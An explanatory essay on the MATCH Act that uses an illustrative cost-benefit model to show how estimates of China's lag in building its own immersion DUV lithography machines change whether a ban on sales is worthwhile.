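Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, defended the MATCH Act with an estimate of the lag. He argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China can't make its own chips without these tools and that "they likely won't be able to for years to come". The first claim is too strong, because Chinese tools can already do much of the work of making older chips. On the second, he didn't say how many years he meant, and the number can change the decision.

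Suppose a government is considering a ban on all sales of immersion DUV machines to China. Let T be the number of years until Chinese machines could replace the foreign ones. The other inputs are invented:

- Each year that Chinese fabs go without new machines is worth $12 billion to the government in security terms.
- Toolmakers lose $6 billion in sales for each of the T years in which China would otherwise have bought from them.
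- Retaliation and a quarrel with allies cost $10 billion once.
- The ban makes Chinese companies work harder, so their machines arrive one year sooner.

The net benefit in billions of dollars is then

12 × (T − 1) − 6 × T − 10

The ban loses $10 billion if T is two years and gains $26 billion if T is eight, with a break-even point of about 3.7 years. A government will therefore reject the ban if it estimates T at two years and adopt it if it estimates eight.

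| Believed lag | True lag | Decision | Result | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8 years | No ban | 0 | $26 billion in benefits forgone |
| 8 years | 2 years | Ban | −$10 billion | $10 billion |

In the first case, the government lets sales continue because it thinks China will soon have its own machines, and Chinese fabs keep buying ASML scanners for eight years. In the second case, ASML loses its Chinese customers to a Chinese rival, and the fabs are short of machines for only a year.

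The first mistake costs more here only because each year of denial is valued at $12 billion. At $8 billion, the break-even lag rises to nine years, and the ban would lose $2 billion even if the lag were eight years. If a year of denial is worth less than the sales it costs, no lag is long enough to justify the ban. Supporters and opponents of the MATCH Act could therefore agree on every forecast and still disagree about the Act because they value a year of denial differently.

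Stockpiling reduces both the sales lost to a ban and the ban's benefit. If fabs bought two years' worth of scanners before the ban took effect, toolmakers would keep two years of sales, but the ban would hold the fabs back for two fewer years. With a lag of eight years, the gain from the ban would shrink from $26 billion to $14 billion. A ban on servicing could recover some of the difference by making the stockpiled machines harder to run.

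Published forecasts fall on both sides of the 3.7-year threshold. UBS's forecast of two to five years is for immersion machines in general, while the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2032 to 2038 is for machines that can make 7 nm chips. The government would therefore have to decide which chips it wants to deny China. If it worries about 28 nm chips in weapons, the UBS forecast is more relevant, and the ban might not be worthwhile. If it worries about AI chips at 7 nm and below, the later dates apply and the ban looks better.

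The MATCH Act's test would give the same result for a two-year lag as for an eight-year lag, because it depends on whether China makes a comparable machine now, and in both cases it does not.
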